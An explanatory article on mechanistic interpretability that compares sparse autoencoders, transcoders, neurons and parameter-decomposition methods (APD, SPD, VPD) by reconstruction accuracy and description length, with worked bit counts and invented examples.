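# Comparing rival decompositions of a neural network by accuracy and description length

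## What does it mean to score an explanation of a network by accuracy and length?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training fixes the network's weights, and the network uses them to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, for each input. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output at each position is a probability for every possible next token. Most language models are stacks of attention layers, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the activations at each position separately.

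The working parts of a trained network are not labelled, and researchers disagree about how to divide it. A *decomposition* splits the network's activations or weights into parts, called *units*, that people can study separately. Several recent papers try to rank decompositions by how much of the network's behaviour they reproduce and how long a description they need to do it.

### The rival units

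Neurons are the obvious candidates. In its simplest form, an MLP layer multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. A neuron is one of the numbers between the two multiplications. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. The network's architecture already defines the neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and using only a few directions at once.

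A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is an auxiliary model that rebuilds an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where the d's are learned directions, b is a constant offset, and nearly all the strengths z are zero on any one input. One entry of this learned dictionary is a *latent*. Dictionaries are large. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, 32 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, and allow between 80 and 320 of them to be active at a time. Researchers write L0 for the number of units active on an input.

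A transcoder has much the same form, but it reads an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can replace the layer. A cross-layer transcoder also writes to later layers.

Parameter decomposition cuts up the weights instead. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

in which every product uvᵀ is a matrix of rank one (it reads the activations along the direction v and writes along the direction u) and Δ is a small remainder. The rank-one pieces are *parameter subcomponents*. An auxiliary network predicts, for each subcomponent and each input, a *causal importance* between 0 and 1. Where the value is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without affecting the output. In their four-layer model about 10,000 subcomponents are in use, and on average 205 of them have a causal importance above zero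 at any one position.

Like a subcomponent, a transcoder latent has a vector to read with and a vector to write with. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) recasts the transcoder as a method of parameter decomposition for this reason. However, subcomponents and the remainder must add up to the original matrix, while no constraint relates a transcoder's vectors to the weights of the layer it replaces.

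To explain a particular output, a decomposition needs a rule for which units are active on the given input. The rule is an encoder for SAEs and transcoders, causal importances for subcomponents, or a cut-off such as "the fifty strongest" for neurons. A decomposition together with its rule is an *account*.

### Why plausible labels do not settle the matter

A natural way to judge an account is to check whether its units make sense, but a modern dictionary has too many for a person to check them all. SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), while studies that inspect latents by hand usually cover around a hundred. Language models are therefore now used instead. One model reads text fragments that activate a latent and writes a short label, and another grades the label, for instance by using it to guess which fragments activate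 the latent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to extract SAE latents and then propose, test and refine explanations of them. The user can choose to run the whole process without stopping to confirm each step.

This machinery labels whatever units it receives. Researchers applied it to neurons before SAE latents, and it also works on pieces of weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 10,000 of these pieces, called subcomponents, from up to 30 examples each. Because starting from either SAE latents or subcomponents produces thousands of sensible labels, the labels don't show which units were the right ones to start from.

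Experiments support this worry. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Although the random networks had learned nothing, in many settings their latents received automated scores close to those from the trained networks, especially in the larger models. The labels may still have been accurate, because latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the network, keeping some of its vectors at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

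Grading units one at a time also misses faults that appear only when units are compared. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of latents that split a concept arbitrarily, with each latent active on a different, random-looking share of mathematical terms. Either latent seems to have a single clear meaning when examined alone.

The scores still have some value. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, includes a similar comparison on a one-billion-parameter model. SAEs from the trained network had only a slight advantage in automated interpretability but a large one on most of the other measures, including sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a known concept. Someone has to choose the concepts for such tests in advance, and the tests were built for latents, so they are awkward for comparing a latent with a piece of a weight matrix.

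Researchers lack a basis for choosing between explanations that each look sound in isolation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite a case in which two groups proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model on the same algorithmic task. The virtues they recommend for deciding such cases include simplicity and accuracy, which they define as the probability of the observed data given the explanation. Neither definition mentions neurons, latents or weights. This makes scoring by accuracy and length appealing, because in principle anyone can measure both without first deciding what sort of thing a unit should be.

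### Three measures of accuracy

A researcher tests an account on behaviour by building a *replacement model*, which is the original network with one or more layers swapped for the account. The account's active units compute a substitute for those layers' output, the rest of the network runs as usual, and the researcher compares the result with the original network's.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares activations. If x is the true activation vector, x̂ the rebuilt one and x̄ the average over the data, then

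FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where E denotes the average over inputs. A value of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average; some authors report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU. The measure is cheap, but it weighs errors by their size alone, whether or not later layers make any use of the direction in which they fall. A respectable value is also weak evidence about the units. On artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, Korznikov and colleagues found that three out of four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71 while recovering only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions.

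Cross-entropy (CE) degradation measures how much worse the replacement model predicts text than the original network does. It is the replacement model's cross-entropy loss minus the original's, where the loss is the average of −log p and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The network that Bushnaq and colleagues study has a loss of 2.71. When they keep only the subcomponents with a causal importance above zero, the loss rises to 2.94, a degradation of 0.23. With natural logarithms, this means that the geometric mean of the probability on the correct token falls to about 79 per cent of its original value. Some layers matter little and are easy to replace, so Heap and colleagues divide the degradation by the degradation caused by setting the same activations to zero.

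KL divergence compares the two models' entire output distributions. With P for the original's probabilities and Q for the replacement's,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

summed over every token t in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. CE degradation gives no such guarantee, since a replacement model can gain on some tokens what it loses on others and come out level while predicting quite differently. If the aim is to explain this particular network, mistakes included, KL divergence is the better measure.

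The choice of accuracy measure can determine which decomposition scores better. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that on the language model Gemma 3 4B, a sparse selection of neurons with a small learned correction had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), so it was more accurate by the first measure and less accurate by the second.

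### Length as the cost of a message

L0, a count of the units an explanation uses, is the usual proxy for length. It is easy to compute, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it counts a highly complex unit the same as a very simple one. They distinguish L0 from description length, the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and from the length of the shortest program that would generate the explanation.

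In statistics, Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length (MDL) principle recommends the hypothesis that allows the shortest total description of the data. In the early 1990s, Zemel and Hinton's *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length* used this principle to train autoencoders. They imagined a sender who must communicate each input vector to a receiver, and counted the bits needed for three things: the code for each input, the instructions for turning codes back into inputs, and the corrections for the remaining errors. In the simplest case, the code identifies one winning hidden unit out of H, which takes at most log₂H bits. Their networks learned to represent the position of a shape in a small image by a bump of activity across many hidden units, which takes few bits to send because the receiver needs little more than the location of the bump's centre.

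Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the same picture to SAEs. A sender wants a friend to have the network's activations, to within some tolerance. For each input she sends the active latents and their strengths; once, she sends the decoder, which turns such lists back into activations. This is a *two-part code*, and the description length is the sum

DL = bits for the lists + bits for the decoder.

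The lists get longer with every new input, while the decoder takes the same number of bits however many inputs follow, so on a large dataset the lists make up nearly all of the total. The same scheme applies to other kinds of explanation. For a parameter decomposition, the sender transmits the subcomponents once and then specifies which of them are needed at each position. The exact number of bits depends on the code that sender and receiver agree on.

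Length alone is not a useful score, since an empty message is the shortest of all. Accuracy can be included in two ways. The *constrained form*, which Ayonrinde and colleagues adopt, fixes a tolerance ε and selects the explanation with the smallest description length among those whose loss stays below ε. The *summed form*, which Zemel and Hinton use, measures errors in bits, adds them to the description length and minimises the total. This form has no explicit tolerance, but it still requires someone to choose a variance, because the error term in their formula is the squared error divided by twice a fixed variance.

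Adding description length directly to prediction error doesn't work for a language model's predictions. The model in Bushnaq and colleagues has a vocabulary of 50,277 entries, so a sender can name the next token outright in under 16 bits to a receiver who needs only that token. An explanation that uses more bits than this at each position, as almost any will once several units are active, can never save as many bits as it uses. Anyone who adds length to prediction error must therefore multiply the error by some weight, in bits per unit of loss, and that weight is as much a choice as the tolerance is.

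### Frontiers, and a case where they cross

Most accounts come in several versions. For example, a researcher can train a transcoder to use 8 or 64 latents per input, or raise the causal importance at which a subcomponent counts as active. Each version has a length and an accuracy, and the curve of the best accuracy at each length is the account's *frontier*. One account *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as accurate at every length and more accurate at some. A researcher can then rank the two accounts without choosing a tolerance or a weight. Bushnaq and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor for comparisons of this type, but say that the objects compared should involve a similar amount of computational machinery.

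In an invented example, account A has a dictionary of 1,024 latents, so naming one takes 10 bits. Account B has 262,144 latents, so naming one takes 18 bits. In both, recording the strength of an active latent takes another 6 bits.

| Active units (L0) | A: bits per token | A: CE degradation | B: bits per token | B: CE degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 0.60 | 120 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 160 | 0.35 | 240 | 0.34 |
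| 20 | 320 | 0.24 | 480 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 640 | 0.16 | 960 | 0.05 |

By L0, B is better because it is more accurate in every row. In bits, which is better depends on how much an error matters. If we draw straight lines between the points, the two curves cross at about 360 bits and a degradation of 0.23. A researcher who can tolerate a degradation of 0.40 should choose A, which needs 160 bits to B's 240. One who can tolerate only 0.20 should choose B, which needs 480 bits to A's 640. The choice in the summed form likewise depends on the weight given to loss. At 1,000 bits per unit of loss, A is better, with a best total of 510 bits to B's 580. At 3,000, B is better, with a best total of 840 bits to A's 1,040.

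The table leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionaries. If every latent's direction is 768 numbers at 8 bits each, B's dictionary takes about 1.6 billion bits and A's about 6 million. Spread over 500 million tokens, B's dictionary adds about 3 bits per token, which hardly matters. Over one million tokens, it adds about 1,600 bits per token, which makes A the shorter explanation at every tolerance both can meet.

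## How many bits does a sparse-autoencoder account take?

The bit counts in the invented example above came from a simple formula that Ayonrinde and colleagues introduced for SAEs in a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper. The paper also gives a more exact code and a procedure for choosing between SAEs of different sizes. Later authors have changed parts of the code.

### What the sender transmits

Naming one active latent in a dictionary of D takes log₂D bits. Its strength is a real number, which would take endless bits to state exactly, so the sender rounds it to B bits. The length for one input is then at most about

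DL ≈ L0 × (B + log₂D).

To find B, Ayonrinde and colleagues lower the precision until the rounding starts to push the loss over the tolerance.

The formula is an upper bound because it ignores how often things happen. If sender and receiver both know the frequencies, they can agree on short codewords for common values and long ones for rare values. The average length is then the entropy

H = −Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log₂ pᵢ(a)

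where pᵢ(a) is the share of inputs on which latent i takes the rounded value a, with zero as one of the values. A latent that is either on or off never needs more than one bit per input, and one that is nearly always off needs far less. Suppose that 25,000 latents fire independently and equally often, with 65 active on an average input. Stating which ones are active takes about 650 bits under the entropy code and about 950 under the simple formula.

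Since the sender transmits the decoder only once, Ayonrinde and colleagues assume a large dataset and leave the decoder's bits out of the total. This is reasonable as long as the dictionary stays the same size while the dataset grows.

In symbols, the constrained form of the score is

MDL_ε(x) = min DL(SAE), subject to Loss(x, x̂) < ε.

An SAE that reaches the minimum is *ε-MDL-optimal*. The loss can be the squared error in the activations or the CE degradation. In practice, a researcher trains a set of SAEs that all meet the tolerance ε and keeps the one with the lowest H, which may not be the lowest possible. The SAE chosen may also change with ε. When a reader asked whether the curves of two SAEs could cross, the authors replied that they expected so at a fixed precision but had not tested it.

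### Why L0 alone favours very wide dictionaries

A larger dictionary can hold more specialised directions, so it usually needs fewer active latents to reach the same error. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate entry for every activation vector. Each vector then needs only one active latent and the error is zero, so this is the best possible account by L0, even though it is only a lookup table.

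Counting bits changes the ranking, because each doubling of the dictionary adds one bit for every active latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with an existing SAE that has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, for one layer of the language model GPT-2. They allow 7 bits for each strength and compare the SAE with two extremes.

| What the sender transmits | Active entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
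| SAE latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| The raw activation vector | 768 | 5,376 |
| One entry for each possible 128-token text | 1 | 13,993 |

The last figure is too high. An index into 50,257¹²⁸ entries takes 1,999 bits, which were multiplied by 7, according to the paper's discussion section. The formula adds the 7 bits instead, which gives 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but it is the only inexact one, since it explains 93 per cent of the variance. The calculation uses a single trained SAE, so it cannot show which width would be best for GPT-2.

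By the same formula, widening the dictionary to 50,000 latents would shorten the description only if L0 fell from 65 to 62. With 25 million latents, L0 would have to fall to 44. An SAE of that size with an L0 of 50 would look clearly better by L0, but its description would be longer, at about 1,580 bits per token.

However, the length of the index alone does not rule out a lookup table. The table in the GPT-2 example needs a long index because it covers every possible text. A table that covers only the activations in a dataset of 500 million tokens needs an index of 29 bits, far less than the SAE's 1,405. But this table fails on new text, so measuring the tolerance on held-out data excludes it. Its decoder also gains a row with every token, so the decoder adds more than 5,000 bits per token however large the dataset becomes. Leaving the decoder out of the total is therefore safe only for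 dictionaries much smaller than the data.

### Choosing an SAE for handwritten digits

In the 2024 paper, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths and sparsities on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained most of them for more than 1,000 passes through the data and kept those with a mean squared error of about 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each strength to about 5 bits changed the error by roughly 0.0001, about as much as the error varied between settings.

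Description length was lowest at an intermediate width. In narrow SAEs with many active latents, the length grew in proportion to L0 because most of the bits encoded the latents' strengths. These latents looked like small fragments or blurs that could belong to almost any digit. In very wide SAEs with few active latents, most of the bits encoded the latents' indices, and the latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. At the width with the shortest description, the latents were longer strokes that several digits share.

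A person would probably choose strokes as the parts of a digit, which is the main evidence that short descriptions are also good ones. This evidence comes from one dataset of simple images, and the judgement that strokes are more meaningful rests on looking at samples. Description length also began to rise at about the width where *dead* latents, which never activate, became more common, though this link was not tested systematically. If it held elsewhere, counting dead latents would be an easy way to help choose the width.

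### Feature splitting as a coding question

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. This *feature splitting* can be useful or wasteful, and Ayonrinde and colleagues take an example of each from earlier work on language models. In the useful case, a latent for mathematical terminology split into separate latents for such things as quantifiers and category theory. In the wasteful case, an SAE learned dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

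Their toy model has two concepts, A and B, each either present or absent. One SAE has a latent for each concept and activates both when both concepts are present. The other has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", and activates at most one at a time. The two SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well, and the three-latent SAE always has the lower L0. A calculation with each concept present on 10 per cent of inputs shows that description length depends on how often the concepts coincide.

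| Inputs with both concepts | L0, unsplit | L0, split | Bits, unsplit | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The third latent saves bits when the concepts nearly always occur together, but wastes bits when they are independent. Description length therefore gives a rule for when to split, while L0 always favours splitting.

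The rule depends on coding each latent separately. Either list can be worked out from the other, so a sender who used the relations between latents would need the same number of bits for both, 0.938 in the first row and 0.680 in the second. The rule ranks one dictionary above the other only because it doesn't allow that sender's code.

### Latents that can be understood separately

Ayonrinde and colleagues have a reason for coding latents separately. They argue that compression is not enough for interpretability, and add a condition called *independent additivity*. If e(z) is the explanation of a list of active latents, the condition is

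e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

so that a person who understands each latent alone also understands the combination. For activations the sum is ordinary vector addition, and for verbal labels it is roughly a matter of putting the words side by side, as in "big blue bouncy ball". Without the condition, a person might have to study combinations. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs, before counting larger groups.

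A linear decoder meets the condition because each active latent adds its own vector to the output whatever else is active. Nonlinear decoders generally don't meet it, because the effect of one latent could depend on all the others, so Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude them even when they would compress the activations into a shorter message.

They do allow latents arranged in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is. In their example, a standard SAE might use separate latents for birds and for other animals, while a tree has a latent for animals and, below it, one for birds. The sender transmits the bird latent's state only when an animal is present. If half of all inputs contain an animal and half of the animals are birds, the separate latents take 1.62 bits and the tree takes 1.50. But L0 rises from 0.50 to 0.75, because a bird now activates two latents. A person has to read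 a child together with its parent, but can still understand each tree without the others.

Requiring independent additivity makes the score less neutral than a pure bit count, because it excludes nonlinear decoders in advance. A reader who thinks that a network combines its concepts nonlinearly has no reason to accept this rule. The argument for it is about human working memory, so it would hold even if the network worked quite differently.

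### Several explanations with the same score

With a standard SAE, one activation vector can have several explanations that are equally sparse and equally accurate. Suppose a dictionary contains directions f₁ and f₂ and a third direction f₃ = f₂ − 3f₁. Then

f₁ + f₂ = 4f₁ + f₃.

The left side activates the first two latents at strength 1, while the right side activates the first at strength 4 and the third at strength 1. Both have an L0 of 2 and reconstruct the vector exactly. If the latents' labels are even slightly wrong, the two lists can lead to very different verbal explanations, because the second multiplies any error in the label of f₁ by four. An SAE dictionary has many more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so some linear relations among its directions are inevitable, and approximate relations also count if some error is tolerated.

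In practice, people read the list that the encoder outputs. But a different encoder, trained with the same decoder, could output the other list, and neither L0 nor reconstruction error gives a reason to prefer the first.

Description length can sometimes break the tie. The simple formula gives 2 × (B + log₂D) bits for both lists, but the entropy code can give different lengths if one list uses rarer values. If the first latent, when active, has strength 1 with probability 1/2 and strength 4 with probability 1/16, encoding its strength takes 1 bit in the first list, where it is 1, and 4 bits in the second, where it is 4. If everything else takes the same number of bits, the first list is shorter.

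The problem is that the frequencies are counts of the encoder's own output. If an encoder regularly produced the second kind of list, strength 4 would be common and so take fewer bits, which means each encoder's frequencies make its own lists look short. The fair comparison is between complete encoders, each with its own frequencies, over the whole dataset. One encoder will usually have the shortest description, but the definition of an ε-MDL-optimal SAE doesn't guarantee that only one SAE reaches the minimum.

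The dictionaries also vary between training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trains several SAE designs on GPT-2 Small from different random starting points and compares the resulting dictionaries. For TopK, a common design, with exactly 32 active latents per input, explained variance rounded to 0.89 for every start. Two measures of agreement between the dictionaries were only 0.83 and 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. These SAEs have the same L0 and width, so the simple formula assigns them the same length. Their entropies might differ slightly, but a small difference in bits would be a weak reason to call one dictionary right and another wrong.

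### Revisions of the code

Later work often keeps the idea of compression but doesn't count bits. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of the latents' strengths as the length of the message. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0 and treat the decoder as something sender and receiver already share. Neither measure penalizes a wide dictionary. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for every dictionary entry that is used at all, equal to the entry's largest strength anywhere in the data. This is only a rough stand-in for the bits needed to state the entry's direction.

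Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, revise the 2024 score most thoroughly. Two of the authors, Pearce and Sharkey, also worked on the original. Their units are blocks of b directions that switch on together, so an active block contributes a point in a b-dimensional space where a single latent contributes a point on a line. With G blocks, k of them active, and N tokens, the length per token is

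L = log₂(G choose k) + bits for the strengths + bits for the residual + (bits for the dictionary) / N.

The first term counts sets of active blocks, so the sender no longer needs bits to specify their order. The residual is what the blocks don't reconstruct. The sender corrects it until every account reaches the same accuracy, which avoids the unfair comparison of exact and inexact descriptions in the GPT-2 example. Correcting a direction in which the residual has variance λ takes about ½ log₂(λ/δ) bits if λ is well above the permitted error δ, and almost none if it is well below. The total still includes the bits for the dictionary, divided by the number of tokens. With 32,768 blocks of three directions each and 100 million tokens, the dictionary adds about 10 bits per token.

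Grouping directions into blocks reduces the bits needed for indices. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, the equivalent choice in an SAE with the same number of directions is 48 latents out of 24,576, which takes about 497 bits. As blocks grow, the residual takes fewer bits, but the strengths take more because the sender must state b numbers for each active block of b directions.

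Fel and colleagues tested this on the image model DINOv3, with 288 combinations of design, block size, number of blocks and sparsity. To set the permitted error, they degraded the model's activations and checked when simple classifiers trained on them got worse. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until explained variance fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. At the 0.8 level, their main design gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions, and these beat the one-direction version at every number of blocks and every sparsity. In a second design, the best size was between one and three, so ordinary one-direction latents sometimes gave the shortest descriptions. Description length changed little around the best sizes, and Fel and colleagues are more confident that small blocks help in general than that any particular size is best.

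The blocks can also avoid feature splitting. In an older image model, InceptionV1, SAE latents that respond to curves each cover a narrow range of orientations, while a single block covers them all, and its internal coordinates encode the orientation. A dictionary that allows only single directions has to split such a concept, whatever its width. The 2024 score ranks SAEs of different widths, but the best of them may still take more bits than an account whose units are not single directions.

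### Structure in the data

These scores all measure how well an account compresses activations, whose structure comes from both the network's computation and patterns in its inputs. In the MNIST experiment, the SAEs compressed the images directly, so there was no network to explain. The strokes they found are parts of handwritten digits, and the procedure would have selected them whether or not any network used them. Similarly, SAEs trained on Heap and colleagues' random networks had latents with sensible labels, although the networks had learned nothing.

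Mencattini and colleagues show how patterns in the data can determine the shortest account. In their model, each input activates a random set of concepts, and each concept adds its own direction to the activation vector. Suppose that two concepts each occur in 20 per cent of inputs and always occur together. One latent for the pair rebuilds the activations perfectly with an average L0 of 0.2, while two separate latents need 0.4. The single latent gives the shorter account even if the network has separate machinery for each concept, but it would lose that advantage on a dataset where the concepts appeared apart, even if the network's weights stayed the same. More generally, Mencattini and colleagues prove that if the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, any SAE with one concept per latent needs a higher L0 to match its accuracy. The exact size of the penalty depends on strong assumptions,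 such as concept directions at right angles to one another. In experiments with 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, forcing latents towards single concepts raised either the error or L0.

Setting the tolerance in cross-entropy degradation instead of squared error makes the score depend on more of the network, because an account can then leave out details that later layers don't use. The number of bits still depends on how often latents fire in the chosen text, so the dictionary that scores better can change with the dataset, even for the same weights.

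## How do parameter-decomposition methods measure and minimise description length?

Parameter decomposition applies the idea of a short message to the weights instead of the activations. The sender lists the pieces of the weights that the network needs for a given input, and the receiver, who also has the input, runs the network with only those pieces.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, derived three goals for such a list from the minimum description length principle. *Faithfulness* means that the pieces sum to the network's weights, *minimality* that the network uses as few pieces as possible on each input, and *simplicity* that each piece contains as little machinery as possible. The goals only work together, since the whole network taken as one piece is faithful and minimal but not simple. Splitting the network into individual weights is faithful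 and simple but not minimal, because almost every input requires nearly all of them. Braun and colleagues similarly reject neurons as the pieces, because a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate but, in their view, longer than necessary.

Three methods have pursued these goals: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025), stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, April 2026).

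| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece | A vector covering all the weights | A rank-one part of one matrix | A rank-one part of one matrix |
| Faithfulness | Penalty on the gap between the sum and the weights | The same penalty | A remainder makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps it small |
| Minimality | The k pieces with the largest estimated effect must reproduce the output | Penalty on causal importance, with random removal of unimportant pieces | The same, plus removals chosen to do the most damage |
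| Simplicity | Penalty that approximates rank | Rank one by construction | Rank one, plus a penalty on frequent use |

### The bit count behind APD

An APD component has an entry for every weight in the network, so it can span several layers. Braun and colleagues start from the special case where every component is a rank-one piece of a single matrix. With C components, listing an active one takes log₂C bits for its index and α bits for its attribution, an estimate of its effect on the output. The simple SAE formula has the same form, with a latent's strength in place of the attribution.

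They treat a component of higher rank as several rank-one pieces that share an index. Two pieces that are always active together take 2 log₂C + 2α bits as separate components, but only log₂C + 2α bits as one. (Fel and colleagues' blocks save index bits in the same way.) The length for an input x is then

L(x) = Σ (log₂C + α × rank)

where the sum runs over the active components and a component's rank is its total over all the weight matrices.

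The value of α determines how finely the method divides the network. As α grows without limit, every component shrinks to rank one. At α = 0, the best decomposition is the whole network as a single component, because a receiver who has all the weights can reproduce every output without a list of active components. Compression alone therefore gives no reason to take a network apart. The α term penalises the use of large components for each input, and Braun and colleagues leave the choice of α to the researcher.

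Neither the number of active components nor their rank has a useful gradient, so APD trains on substitutes. It estimates each component's effect from gradients, runs the network on the sum of the k components with the largest effects, and penalises any difference from the original output. It replaces rank with the sum of |λ|ᵖ over a component's singular values λ, with p between 0 and 1. With p = 0.5, this sum is 2 for a matrix with two singular values of 1, but 1.19 for a rank-one matrix with the same Frobenius norm.

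A few components can reproduce a network's output without being the network's own mechanisms. Braun and colleagues give the example of taking a set of expert networks unrelated to the original and adding to each an equal share of the difference between the original weights and the experts' sum. The adjusted experts sum exactly to the original, and using one at a time is enough to match its performance. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues require that removing the inactive components, partly or wholly and in any combination, does not change the output. APD's training loss, however, only tests removing them all at once.

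### What SPD changed

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identify three obstacles to using APD on larger networks. Its components take too much memory. Its results depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. Finally, gradients are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

Rank-one subcomponents solve the memory problem because each can be stored as a pair of vectors. The four-layer language model that VPD later decomposed has about 28 million weights in its 24 matrices, and the decomposition starts with 38,912 subcomponents. Storing these as pairs of vectors takes about 121 million numbers, compared with about 1.1 trillion if they were stored as APD components.

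Causal importances replace both k and the gradients. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is the subcomponent's causal importance on the input and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, one with g = 0.95 loses at most 5 per cent, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and intact. The masked network must still match the original's output, while a penalty on Σgᵖ pushes the importances towards zero. Training therefore samples the partial removals that APD's definition required but its loss did not test.

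SPD has no separate penalty for simplicity because it fixes the rank of each subcomponent at one. This avoids APD's conflict between simplicity and faithfulness, where the penalty on singular values tends to shrink the components so that they no longer sum to the original weights. Fixing the rank also removes the bit count, since SPD's loss contains neither log₂C nor α. Only the number of important subcomponents remains as a measure of length.

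Rank-one pieces are not always unique. For example, a two-by-two identity matrix is the sum of two rank-one matrices along any pair of perpendicular directions. If the network needs the whole matrix on every input, all these pairs have the same loss. In their 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues accept this ambiguity because the pieces are always important together and belong in one larger component. They leave grouping the pieces to later work, since the groups were easy to see in their toy models.

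Other methods do not require the pieces to sum to the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) mentions Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which also looks for sparsely active directions in parameter space but reconstructs gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights.

### VPD's loss in full

VPD addresses two weaknesses of SPD. Random masks rarely hit on the combinations of removals that do the most harm, and some rank-one pieces contain more than one mechanism. With the coefficients that Bushnaq and colleagues used for the four-layer model, the loss is

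L = 0.5 R₁ + 0.5 R₂ + 0.0002 M + 0.0001 F + 10⁷ Q.

R₁ and R₂ measure accuracy as the KL divergence between the original network's output and the masked network's. For R₁, an adversary sets the values of r by gradient ascent to maximise the divergence. For R₂, the values are random. Both apply the masks to a random subset of the 24 matrices at a time, so that training covers a wider range of removals. Neither term measures how well the finished decomposition withstands a stronger adversary.

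M and F measure length. Over a batch of N token positions, let s be the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent, which is simply the number of positions that need it if every importance is 0 or 1. Then

M = (1/N) Σ s

F = (1/N) Σ s log₂(1 + s)

with both sums running over all subcomponents. M is the importance-minimality term and F the frequency-minimality term. During training p falls from 2 to 0.4. An importance of 0.5 therefore adds 0.25 to s at the start and 0.76 at the end, so s moves closer to a plain count.

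Q is the mean squared entry of the remainders. A remainder can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of computation that is missing from the components. VPD penalises the remainder's size and also defines its causal importance as zero, so the masks can remove it at any position.

The score adds length and accuracy terms together, so their coefficients determine how much accuracy must improve to justify a given increase in length. For a subcomponent active at 1 per cent of the 32,768 positions in a batch, each use carries a penalty of about 0.001, so keeping it active at one more position is worthwhile only if this reduces KL divergence by at least about that much. The total score is not measured in bits. It was 24.62 when training ended, of which the remainder penalty contributed 24.0, the two accuracy terms 0.41 and the two length terms 0.22.

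The loss also leaves out the length of the rule that determines which subcomponents are active. SPD used a tiny network for each subcomponent, whose only input was how strongly the activations matched that subcomponent's reading direction. VPD uses a single transformer, whose input is the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the network it helps to explain. Applying the account to new text requires the transformer, but the receiver of a finished list doesn't need it, just as the receiver of an SAE's message doesn't need the encoder.

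Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that they chose the best loss terms, and the evidence that these terms work comes only from small networks. *Weights Read and Write Features* reports that VPD gives uninterpretable pieces on larger models, and that editing the model through these pieces works poorly.

### Why a frequently used piece costs more

Rank alone is a poor measure of simplicity because two rank-one matrices can sum to a third. If two circuits write along the same direction u, then

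uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

and a single subcomponent can contain both. The term M gives no reason to separate them. Whenever the combined subcomponent is important, at least one of its parts would be, so a split can't lower the total number of uses.

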